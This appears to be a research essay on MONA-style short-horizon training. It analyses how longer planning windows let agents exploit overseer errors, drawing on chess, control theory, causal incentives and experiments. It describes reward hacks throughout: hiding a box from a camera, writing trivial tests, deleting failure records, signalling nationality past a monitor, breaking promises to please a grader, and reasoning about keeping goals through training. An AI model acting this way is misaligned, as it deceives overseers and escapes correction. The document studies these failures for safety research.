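Suppose an agent has $b$ possible actions at every step, so an N-step window offers $b^N$ plans, each with its own end state. To isolate the effect of selection, let all the plans be equally good. The overseer's rating of each end state has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent picks the plan with the highest rating, which is simply the one with the largest error $e_i$. On average, that error is at most

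$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln b}$$

To see why, take any positive number $t$. The exponential function curves upwards, and the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, so

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]}\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,e^{\,t e_i}=b^N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2N\ln b}/\sigma$ gives the limit above.

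The table shows this calculation for four actions per step. The last column is for a different overseer, who rates 999 in 1,000 end states correctly but overrates the other 1 in 1,000 so much that a plan ending there scores higher than every honest plan.

| Window N | Plans | Average error of the chosen plan | Upper limit | Chance that a badly overrated state is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0σ | 1.7σ | 0.4% |
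| 2 | 16 | 1.8σ | 2.4σ | 1.6% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.8σ | 3.3σ | 23% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 3.6σ | 4.1σ | 98% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4.3σ | 4.7σ | Almost 100% |

Neither overseer gets any less accurate as the window grows. The agent just has more ratings to choose from.

This does not always make the agent's choice worse. Suppose the plans also differ in true value, with the same normal spread as the errors. On average, half of the chosen plan's rating then reflects true value, and that true value rises from 0.7σ with a one-step window to 2.6σ with a six-step window. The rating overstates the plan's value by more as the window grows, but the agent still chooses better plans. The last column of the table is more worrying because a plan with a rare, large error outranks every good plan, and reward hacks look more like this case.

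If no rating can be wrong by more than ε, the chosen plan's rating can't be either, so the earlier bounds already account for selection. But an agent that searches widely may choose a plan whose rating is wrong by nearly ε, even when the typical error is far smaller. Discounting reduces the effect because it multiplies an error at the end of the window by $\gamma^N$. The discounted limit peaks at a window of five steps with γ = 0.9 and fifty steps with γ = 0.99.

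A trained agent doesn't compare every possible plan. If training in effect compares n attempts, the limit depends on ln n instead of N ln b, and is 5.3σ for a million attempts. This applies even to a one-step window. A shorter window leaves fewer options, but there can still be a vast number of them, because one step of a language model may be a whole page of text.

### When errors are correlated

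The derivation doesn't assume that errors are independent, so the limit also holds for correlated errors, though the actual value can be much lower. An error that affects all ratings equally cancels when the agent compares them. If the errors in every pair of ratings have correlation ρ, the average error of the chosen plan relative to the others is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

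Errors may also come in clusters, since plans with the same early steps often lead to similar states. Suppose the 4,096 plans in the six-step window form 64 groups of 64, and the overseer overrates either a whole group or none of it. With the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one plan leads to an overrated state drops from 98% to 6%. But an overrated group would contain one in 64 of all the plans, so training that tries plans at random would soon find it.

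A developer could measure how much an agent selects for its overseer's mistakes by having a second overseer, who plays no part in training, re-rate end states from the trained agent and from random plans. If the ratings drop much more on average for the agent's end states than for those from random plans, the agent has probably been selecting for those mistakes. This method won't detect mistakes that both overseers make.

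### Losses pushed past the horizon

Chess programs of the 1960s and early 1970s had a related problem. They searched a fixed number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula, largely by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, coined the term *horizon effect* for the errors that arise when the formula and the stopping point of the search interact. The program ignores anything the formula fails to detect at that point.

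Berliner's thesis *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example in which a black pawn is about to trap White's bishop. The program plays White and searches three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If it first offers a pawn, Black's best reply is to take it, and the bishop's retreat becomes the last move in the search. The program then checks only for captures, finds none that win the bishop, and scores the bishop as safe. The threat is still there on the next turn, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

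Programs also counted gains they could not keep. In another of Berliner's positions, White wants a knight on a central square, but Black can drive it away with one pawn move. A program that searches five moves ahead first exchanges pawns and rooks, so that the knight reaches the square on the last move of the search. Black's pawn move then falls just beyond the search, so the program commits to the exchanges and gains nothing from them.

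An overseer who misses a coming problem can mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose a data migration is about to fail, which carries a penalty of 10, and the agent can take a penalty of 1 to delay the failure until just after the window. If the overseer rates the resulting state as healthy, delaying appears to leave the agent 9 better off, and it will appear so again the next time. If the overseer noticed the coming failure and rated that state at −10, delaying would leave the agent 1 worse off.

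Some programs searched two moves further along the line they were about to choose. Berliner found that the extra search catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two or more, and concluded that moving the horizon is not an adequate cure. Either the position at the end of the search has to be *quiescent*, meaning nothing is about to change its value sharply, or the program has to work out what is about to happen there. For an overseer, this means not rating a project while a migration is half finished or a test run is still going.

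### Deeper searches that choose worse

A deeper search can make decisions worse even when there is no threat to postpone. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studied programs that assume each side will make its best move and score the positions at the end of the search with a fallible formula. Nau proved that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper moves the chance of a correct move toward that of a random choice, unless the search reaches the end of the game. In the simplest of these games, a random choice is correct 50% of the time. As the search deepens, all the available moves are increasingly likely to get the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random.

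The proof assumes independent errors and a very regular game. Nau noted that the effect does not seem to occur in chess or checkers. According to Zuckerman, deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs in popular games. The usual explanation is that nearby positions in real games have related values. These games also differ from MPC because they involve an opponent, while in MPC the controller makes every choice.

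In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied a case closer to MPC, in which a single agent finds its way across maps from a commercial computer game. The agent looks one to ten moves ahead and estimates the remaining distance by ignoring obstacles. In 93% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in search depth made the path longer. The maps were only part of the cause. When they placed the agent in randomly chosen states and turned off its learning, deeper search increased the share of wrong moves in only 17% of problems.

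The standard agent carried out all the moves it had planned before searching again, which corresponds to the fixed blocks described earlier. Searching after every move cut the share of affected problems from 93% to 40% and produced shorter paths. With this change, a deeper search no longer committed the agent to a longer stretch of path.

Luštrek and Bulitko also point to selection as a cause. The agent's distance estimates are never too high, so the most attractive end state is likely to be one whose estimate is much too low, and a deeper search considers more such states. If the estimates are pessimistic (too high), the most attractive states tend to be the accurately judged ones. To test this, they replaced each underestimate with an overestimate of the same size. The share of affected problems fell only to 86%, and severe cases became more common, but the paths were nearly optimal and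 between 3.8 and 7.2 times shorter. Constructing these estimates required the true distances, which a real agent doesn't have. The shorter paths are another reason to prefer an overseer who errs towards rating outcomes too low.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

Selection leaves the overseer's mistakes unchanged, but an agent may be able to cause new ones, for example by hiding a failure or writing a persuasive summary. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find where a training objective gives an agent a reason to do this.

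Everitt and colleagues use a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for the agent's decision, the quantities that make up its reward, and other relevant variables. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which others. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a quantity X if its influence on X affects the reward it can expect. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

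Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. The designers can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues regard this redesign as a special case of MONA with the environment's own reward removed.

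For MONA in general, they prove Theorem 3.1 by tracing the same kind of chain. Let $a_0$ be the current action and $s_1$ the state it produces. (In their own diagram, that state has the same index as the action.) The diagram for ordinary RL contains the chain

$$a_0\to s_1\to s_2\to\cdots\to s_T$$

and every state leads to a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. In one-step MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, and both follow from $s_1$. The agent has an incentive to control $s_1$, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing after them.

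The theorem covers only one step, but the same argument works for longer windows. With N steps, the last rewarded quantity is the judgement at the end of the chain

$$a_0\to s_1\to\cdots\to s_N\to W(s_N)$$

Every state up to $s_N$ lies on this chain, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. The states after $s_N$ have no arrow leading back to a reward that counts, so the agent still has no control incentive over them.

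| Training | What the current action has an incentive to control |
|---|---|
| One-step MONA | $s_1$, the immediate reward and the approval |
| N-step window | $s_1$ to $s_N$, the N rewards and the judgement $W(s_N)$ |
| Ordinary RL | All later states and rewards |

The diagram must also include any overseer who follows the work as it happens. Each state affects what the overseer believes, and those beliefs affect the judgement, so the agent has an incentive to shape them over the whole window. Everitt and colleagues' criterion applies to one decision at a time, so we have to assume a fixed policy for later decisions. The agent's later actions then also lie on the chain leading to the judgement, and the agent can have an incentive to steer them.

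Suppose a software agent earns 2 per step for honest work, and the overseer rates the project at 5 when the window ends. The agent could instead spend one step deleting the records of failed runs and another rewriting the project summary. Neither step earns anything, but together they raise the rating to 12. With a two-step window, the deception earns 12 and honest work earns 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. With a one-step window, deleting the records earns 0 + 5 = 5 if the overseer sees no value in it, and honest work earns 2 + 5 = 7. The two-step agent therefore learns a multi-step hack even though the specified reward contains no error.

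*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to specify what we want from it. Political beliefs are its example, and an overseer's opinion of an agent seems to fit as well. The paper proposes removing the agent's incentive to control the delicate part rather than trying to write a better reward for it. The agent may still influence that part by accident, so the approach also requires the part to be stable enough to withstand unintended influence. An overseer's opinion may not be that stable if the overseer is tired and has come to trust the agent.

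Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams show that an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and that their accuracy depends on the designer's knowledge of what affects what. For example, a ten-step window and a hundred-step window both allow an incentive to influence the overseer, but the diagram doesn't show how much worse the longer one is.

### Judging before or after the consequences

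An overseer who rates an action before it happens bases the rating on the current state and the proposed action, so the agent can raise the rating only through what it proposes. Letting the agent explain its proposal gives the overseer more information, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step hacks more likely.

An overseer who rates the state after N steps needs to predict less, because some of the consequences have already occurred. For example, they would notice if a repair had failed. But the agent has had N actions in which to manipulate the evidence. One contributor to an online discussion of MONA thought it was clearly easier to deceive a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step.

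In the same discussion, Shah suggested a compromise for agents that operate a computer, in which the overseer sees the immediate consequence of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. Shah thought this was probably safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. Theorem 3.1 helps explain why it would be safe. The one-step agent already has an incentive to control $s_1$, so showing that state to the overseer doesn't give the agent an incentive to control anything new.

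How much this concedes depends on the length of a step. Shah also thought that if each action were as small as a click, a step could contain perhaps a hundred actions. Judging the immediate result of such a step would give the agent much the same opportunity to influence the overseer as judging the end of a window of a hundred one-click steps. So the compromise seems safe only if a step is too short for the agent to arrange misleading evidence.

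A developer could also collect both ratings and use the lower one. An agent that made the result look better than it was could not then raise its rating above the original forecast. This would also help against selection, because if each rating is badly wrong in 1 case in 1,000 and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only one case in a million. The agent would still gain from hiding bad results, because they would otherwise lower its rating.

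Another precaution, suggested by the redesigned recommender, is to give the end state to an overseer who has not followed the work. The agent then has no chance to win that person's trust during the work, although it can still tamper with the records they will read.

### Confining plans to states the overseer understands

A terminal region for training would require every window to end in a state the overseer can assess. A developer would reject any plan that ends in a state the overseer can't assess, however high its rating.

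The benefit would come mostly from better judgement inside the region, rather than from having fewer plans. In the six-step example, a region that allows one plan in sixteen leaves 256 of the 4,096 plans and lowers the limit on the average error only from 4.1σ to 3.3σ. If the overseer's errors inside the region are half as large, the limit falls to 2.0σ even with all 4,096 plans available.

The developer also needs a test for whether a state is inside the region, and the agent can select for mistakes in that test. Suppose the test catches 95% of the badly overrated states, so only 1 end state in 20,000 is both overrated and admitted. The chance that the agent can reach at least one such state falls from 98% to 19% with a six-step window, but is back up to 96% with an eight-step window. The test therefore offsets about two extra steps of search.

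An overseer's feeling of understanding is a poor test, because an agent can create that feeling with a clear but false explanation. The developer could instead set fixed criteria, such as a limit on the size of the change, complete logs, and no processes still running. The last of these would also cover Berliner's point about unsettled positions. The agent can still satisfy such criteria in unintended ways, but it cannot relax them by persuading someone.

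### Small disturbances and strict thresholds

Control theorists have found that strict requirements on the end of a plan can make a controller fragile. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) collects cases of this. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright describe the controllers as stable when everything goes as predicted, but losing that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. A companion paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces such failures to limits on the state, or to terminal constraints combined with short windows.

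A well-known textbook example has two state variables, x and y, both of which should be zero. The controller chooses u between 0 and 1, and the next state is

$$x^+=(1-u)\,x,\qquad y^+=u\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

Suppose the window has two steps and every plan must end exactly at zero. If x is not zero, the only permitted plan is u = 1, which moves everything into y, followed by u = 0, which clears y. If x is zero, the controller can choose u = 0 immediately. Without disturbances, it reaches the target in at most two steps.

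Now suppose x starts at 0.001 and y at 1, and a disturbance adds 0.001 to x after every step. Since x is not zero, the controller chooses u = 1 and plans to clear y next. By the next step, the disturbance has returned x to 0.001, so the controller makes the same plan again, and y never falls below 1. A disturbance of one billionth would have the same effect.

The fragility comes from a jump in the controller's output, from u = 1 to u = 0, as x reaches zero. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, notes that MPC frequently produces such jumps. They do not always cause fragility, and here one more step in the window prevents it. With a stage cost of x² + y², a three-step controller brings y to zero first, because it still has time to deal with the tiny x afterwards, so the state stays close to zero.

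A strict approval threshold could trap an agent in the same way. Suppose a software agent can clear warnings or release its program, and every two-step plan must end with a release that has no open warnings. If there is a warning, the only acceptable plan is to clear it and then release. But a routine check produces one trivial new warning after every step, so the agent keeps clearing warnings and never releases the program. Better judgement by the overseer would not help, because the rule doesn't let the overseer use it. Allowing a release with one trivial warning would solve the problem.

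This failure is most likely for an agent that replans and ignores disturbances, as Pannocchia and colleagues say most industrial MPC does. An agent trained on samples would encounter the new warnings during training and could learn to work around them, but only if the rule left it an acceptable way to finish.

A gradual penalty for ending outside the region avoids the sudden jump, but the agent can still choose to end there when the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 3 and the overseer overrates a state by 10, the agent still gains by going there. A developer could combine the two approaches by applying a gradual penalty near the edge of the region and rejecting plans that end further out. The agent would also need an action that is always acceptable, such as stopping to ask for a review. Otherwise it may reach a state from which every plan breaks the rule.

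A threshold based on the overseer's scores also needs a margin for selection. Suppose the overseer scores how well they understand an end state out of ten, with errors of half a point, and the developer wants a true score of at least 6. With four actions per step, the average error of the highest-scoring plan is at most 0.8 points for a one-step window and 2.0 points for a six-step window. The developer would have to set the threshold at about 6.8 for the one-step window and 8 for the six-step window. This margin covers only the average error and assumes that the agent cannot influence the score. It also excludes many states that the overseer understands well enough, and it excludes more of them as the window gets longer.

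## Experiments that vary the window under an overseer

Camera Dropbox is small enough for a computer to find the best plan for every window, from one step to the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues used it to measure how an agent's behaviour changes with the window length N and with the quality of the overseer's judgement.

The game takes place on a 4×4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera beyond the right end of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole. Starting positions vary, but no box starts at an edge, and the agent can always get both boxes into the hole.

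As before, each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, so they wrote an ideal reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. The agent never receives this ideal reward. The approval is the value function of the best policy under the ideal reward. In some runs, the designers added normally distributed errors with standard deviation ε to the approval.

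With accurate approval, the one-step agent did not learn to hack, and hacking became more common as the window grew. To see how this happens, suppose the agent starts directly above a box that is diagonally next to the hole, and the second box is diagonally above and to the right of the first.

The intended route takes four steps. The agent pushes the first box down into the bottom row, walks around it in two steps, and pushes it left into the hole. The hack begins with the same push, which leaves the first box between the camera and the hole. The agent then brings the second box around to the left-hand column, pushes it down into the hole unseen, and returns for the first box. This takes 14 steps. If approval enters once, at the end of the window, the agent behaves as follows:

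| Window N | Without approval | With accurate approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Has no preference between moves | Pushes in one box |
| 4 to 11 | Pushes in one box | Pushes in one box |
| 12 or more | Blocks the camera and pushes in both | Blocks the camera and pushes in both |

A window of 12 steps is enough for a 14-step hack because the hack and the intended route share their first two steps. After taking them, the agent can earn 0.98 by finishing as intended or 1.88 by completing the hack. Farquhar and colleagues warn about this kind of accidental set-up, which here shortens the safe range by two steps. Other starting positions have different thresholds, so the overall share of hacks rises gradually as the window lengthens.

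Accurate approval makes the shortest windows useful, but it does not raise the window length at which hacking starts. When the whole hack fits inside the window, the episode ends before the overseer can rate anything, so the written reward alone determines the behavior.

### When the overseer's ratings are noisy

Farquhar and colleagues found that noisier approval required a longer window for good performance. Even with very noisy approval, some windows gave good performance without any hacking.

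In the position above, a one-step agent gives the correct first move a score of 0.96. A move in the wrong direction scores 0.94, because the agent wastes one step going and another coming back. If the ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the better of these two moves only 56% of the time.

A longer window widens the gap between good and bad plans. With ten steps, a plan that finishes the task still scores 0.96, while one that wanders and ends where it began scores 0.86. The gap is now five times as large, and each plan still contains at most one approval error. The agent also has more end states to choose from, but the bound on the resulting error grows only with the square root of N, more slowly than the penalty for wasted steps, which grows in proportion to N.

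Once no more than N steps remain, the window covers the rest of the episode, so the overseer's errors have no further effect. An agent that has wandered for most of the episode can then still push in a box, unless it has already pushed both boxes into corners where it cannot get behind them.

More surprisingly, very noisy approval (ε = 0.9) led to more hacking than no approval at all, probably because approval narrows the gap in score between finishing and not finishing. Without approval, a ten-step plan that leaves the boxes where they are scores −0.10, so an agent that can score 0.96 by finishing does so at once, and the episode ends. With accurate approval, the unfinished plan scores 0.86, only slightly worse than finishing. If the ratings also have errors of 0.9, some unfinished plan will often look better than finishing.

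The agent then stays in the game and keeps moving the boxes, which can bring it closer to a hack by chance. For example, one box may end up in the bottom row beside the hole and the other directly above the hole. If the agent is standing above the second box, it can score both in five steps, so a window that was too short for the hack at the start is now long enough.

An overseer whose ratings are mostly noise can be less safe than one who gives no ratings. A developer can compensate for a poor overseer by lengthening the window, but only while the window stays shorter than the number of steps left to complete any hack the agent might stumble into.

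### Harder hacks and larger grids

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the length of the hack while keeping the intended task similar. They used four translucent boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the window could be before the agent started to hack.

This agrees with the bounds for hacks that need m set-up steps. Each extra blocking box requires more pushing and walking before the agent can score unseen, so the window can be longer and still contain no wrong reward. Farquhar and colleagues add that, in practice, developers will not know how complicated the available hacks are and should choose the window cautiously.

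Enlarging the grid made less difference. It lengthened both the hack and the intended route, so the agent needed a longer window to do the task, but the overall pattern stayed the same. So a task that takes more steps is not automatically safer with a given overseer. The safe range depends on how much longer the hack is than the work the agent must plan for itself.

### From exact plans to trained networks

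The results so far come from value iteration, which computes the best plan from the game's exact rules. To test whether these results carry over to learning, Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO. For MONA, they cut the recorded episodes into single steps, added accurate approval to each reward, and ran the usual updates. Over ten trials, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera on average, and MONA learned to push in one box.

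Heath calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Behaviour | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm the original result from its own records. They do not come from a new training run.

A one-step agent might avoid a hack because it never tries the hack. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. They show the best of three trials and say the others looked similar.

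The one-step objective explains why unlearning is possible. Where the two routes separate, turning towards the hack scores 0.02 less than continuing on the intended route. The agent gets no credit for the second box while it is still several steps away from pushing it in. If it is already in position, the push earns 1 immediately. MONA removes the incentive to get into position, but it does not discourage the last push, which is a single-step hack.

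### Two-step tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also compared N = 1 with N = 2 in two language-model environments, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods received the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the second step affected the training of the first.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests and then code that had to pass them. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompts told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered.

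With N = 2, the agent got high scores during training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used a list that was already sorted, and the code returned its input. The reward also subtracted 0.002 for each character of code, so returning the list untouched earned 0.016 more than sorting it. Later in training, the agent's code returned a constant.

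With N = 1, the agent scored lower during training but did better on the separate tests. For the same problem, it wrote code that sorted the list. The weights in the reward help explain the difference, because the score for the tests counted for only a tenth as much as the score for the code. When both scores affected the first step, writing good tests mattered little compared with making it easy for the code to pass.

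In the loan environment, an agent that ignores nationality can score at most 0.4 on average, and the one-step agent scored roughly that. The two-step agent scored higher, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor for mentions of nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the two-step agent's score fell sharply, while the one-step agent's stayed about the same. The two-step agent had learned to pass on the forbidden information through the tone of its summaries.

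The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused this. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign, so the agent received a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The two-step agent still left it out of the summary and conveyed it indirectly. They think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried. Removing the penalty would therefore not necessarily lead the agent to state nationality openly in the summary.

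These experiments show that counting one more reward can be enough to produce a hack. But a two-step episode has no intermediate windows, so the experiments cannot show at what window length hacking would begin in a longer task.

A third experiment was inconclusive. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more highly in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices, and agents trained on one auction at a time to bid up to their limits. Both groups bid up to their limits. The agents trained on the whole series tried ways of coordinating, which earned more, but the coordination did not last.

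Farquhar and colleagues attribute the result to the training set-up, which had longer episodes and updated several agents at once. A controller with a long enough window finds the best plan if its optimizer works, but a training algorithm may fail to settle on a strategy that the window rewards, so the absence of a hack does not show that the window was short enough.

### Approval learned from data

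In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's ratings came from an exact solution of the game, but a real overseer would have to estimate them. Heath's learned approval comes from two simple statistical models trained on recorded steps. Heath varied the amount of data and the method of calibrating the predicted probabilities.

None of the runs with learned approval produced strong reward hacking. The best run used a one-step window and showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. The agent's average true return in that run was −0.363. An episode that runs to the deadline without scoring earns −0.50, so the agent mostly failed to get any box into the hole.

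That run had only 1,536 training steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, and none of the pilots had more than 3,072, compared with about a million in the original runs. Most of Heath's settings also used a single random seed. An agent that has barely learned to push in one box has had little chance to learn the longer sequence needed for two, so its hacking rate would probably be zero under almost any approval.

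Heath points out that longer training could improve the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back. The predictions may also be too weak to teach the agent anything, so that it is harmless only because it is incompetent. Training ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps would help separate these explanations. If ordinary RL does not hack either, the absence of hacking cannot be credited to the learned approval. The result would be much more informative if ordinary RL does hack, even without a million-step run.

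### What a network may learn beyond its objective

A predictive controller optimises its objective by construction. When an engineer changes the terminal cost, the next action reflects the change, and a controller with a one-step window ignores the second step. A neural network has no objective written into it this way. Training adjusts it until its behaviour scores well, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour.

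Suppose one network has learned to seek approval for its current step and another to seek high reward over the whole episode. One-step training treats them alike when the same action serves both aims. It corrects the second network only in training situations where pursuing the longer aim reduces immediate reward or approval. This happens often in Camera Dropbox, where every turn towards the hack reduces reward by 0.02. In a large environment, a network could keep a longer aim that rarely reduces its immediate reward or approval.

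Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, noting that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. Their experiment with the hacking policy is reassuring about small networks that revisit the relevant states thousands of times, but less so about a language model that already has habits from earlier training.

There is evidence that language models can learn to aim to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested models from successive stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. This aim is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what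 its developers intend.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. The first copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one thing and the developers or users another, and the second copy's documents swapped those preferences. If the two copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preferences the model follows. The opposite preferences matter because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

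In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

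In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late model therefore mostly followed the preference the documents gave the grader over the one they gave leadership. Across 14 coding tests, the model's choice between harmless styles, such as single or double quotation marks, also moved towards the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents gave users and leadership opposite preferences, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later models simply absorb documents better.

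Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It also gave a much stronger result for a model that another group had trained to hack its tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The evidence comes from one RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may change a model in other ways. The evidence is also from ordinary RL, so it does not show what a short window would do. A model that learned to please its grader under one-step training might care only about the current score. It would then be fairly close to the agent in MONA's theory, which also has an incentive to mislead the overseer. But the model might instead learn to seek high scores in general, and try to raise its scores on later steps whenever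 doing so does not lower the current score.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe reasoning about effects beyond any window. In standard behavioural tests that did not mention training, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without being prompted, that training might reinforce its current action and make similar actions more likely later.

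Ordinary RL counts rewards only up to the end of an episode, so it gives an action no direct credit for its effect on later training. A model that reasons about that effect looks beyond even the longest window. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards during RL. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well during training.

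Approval would do little against such a model, because if it always takes the action the overseer rates highest, training has nothing to correct, however long the window is. Reading the model's reasoning may not be conclusive either. Researchers at OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, models sometimes reasoned about their evaluation so elaborately that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were in training.

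A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a one-step window and one with credit for the whole episode. Researchers could then give both copies documents about what a grader rewards at a later step and see whether either copy changes its first action. A one-step controller would not. If the copy trained with a one-step window did, it would have learned to plan for rewards that its training never credited to that step.
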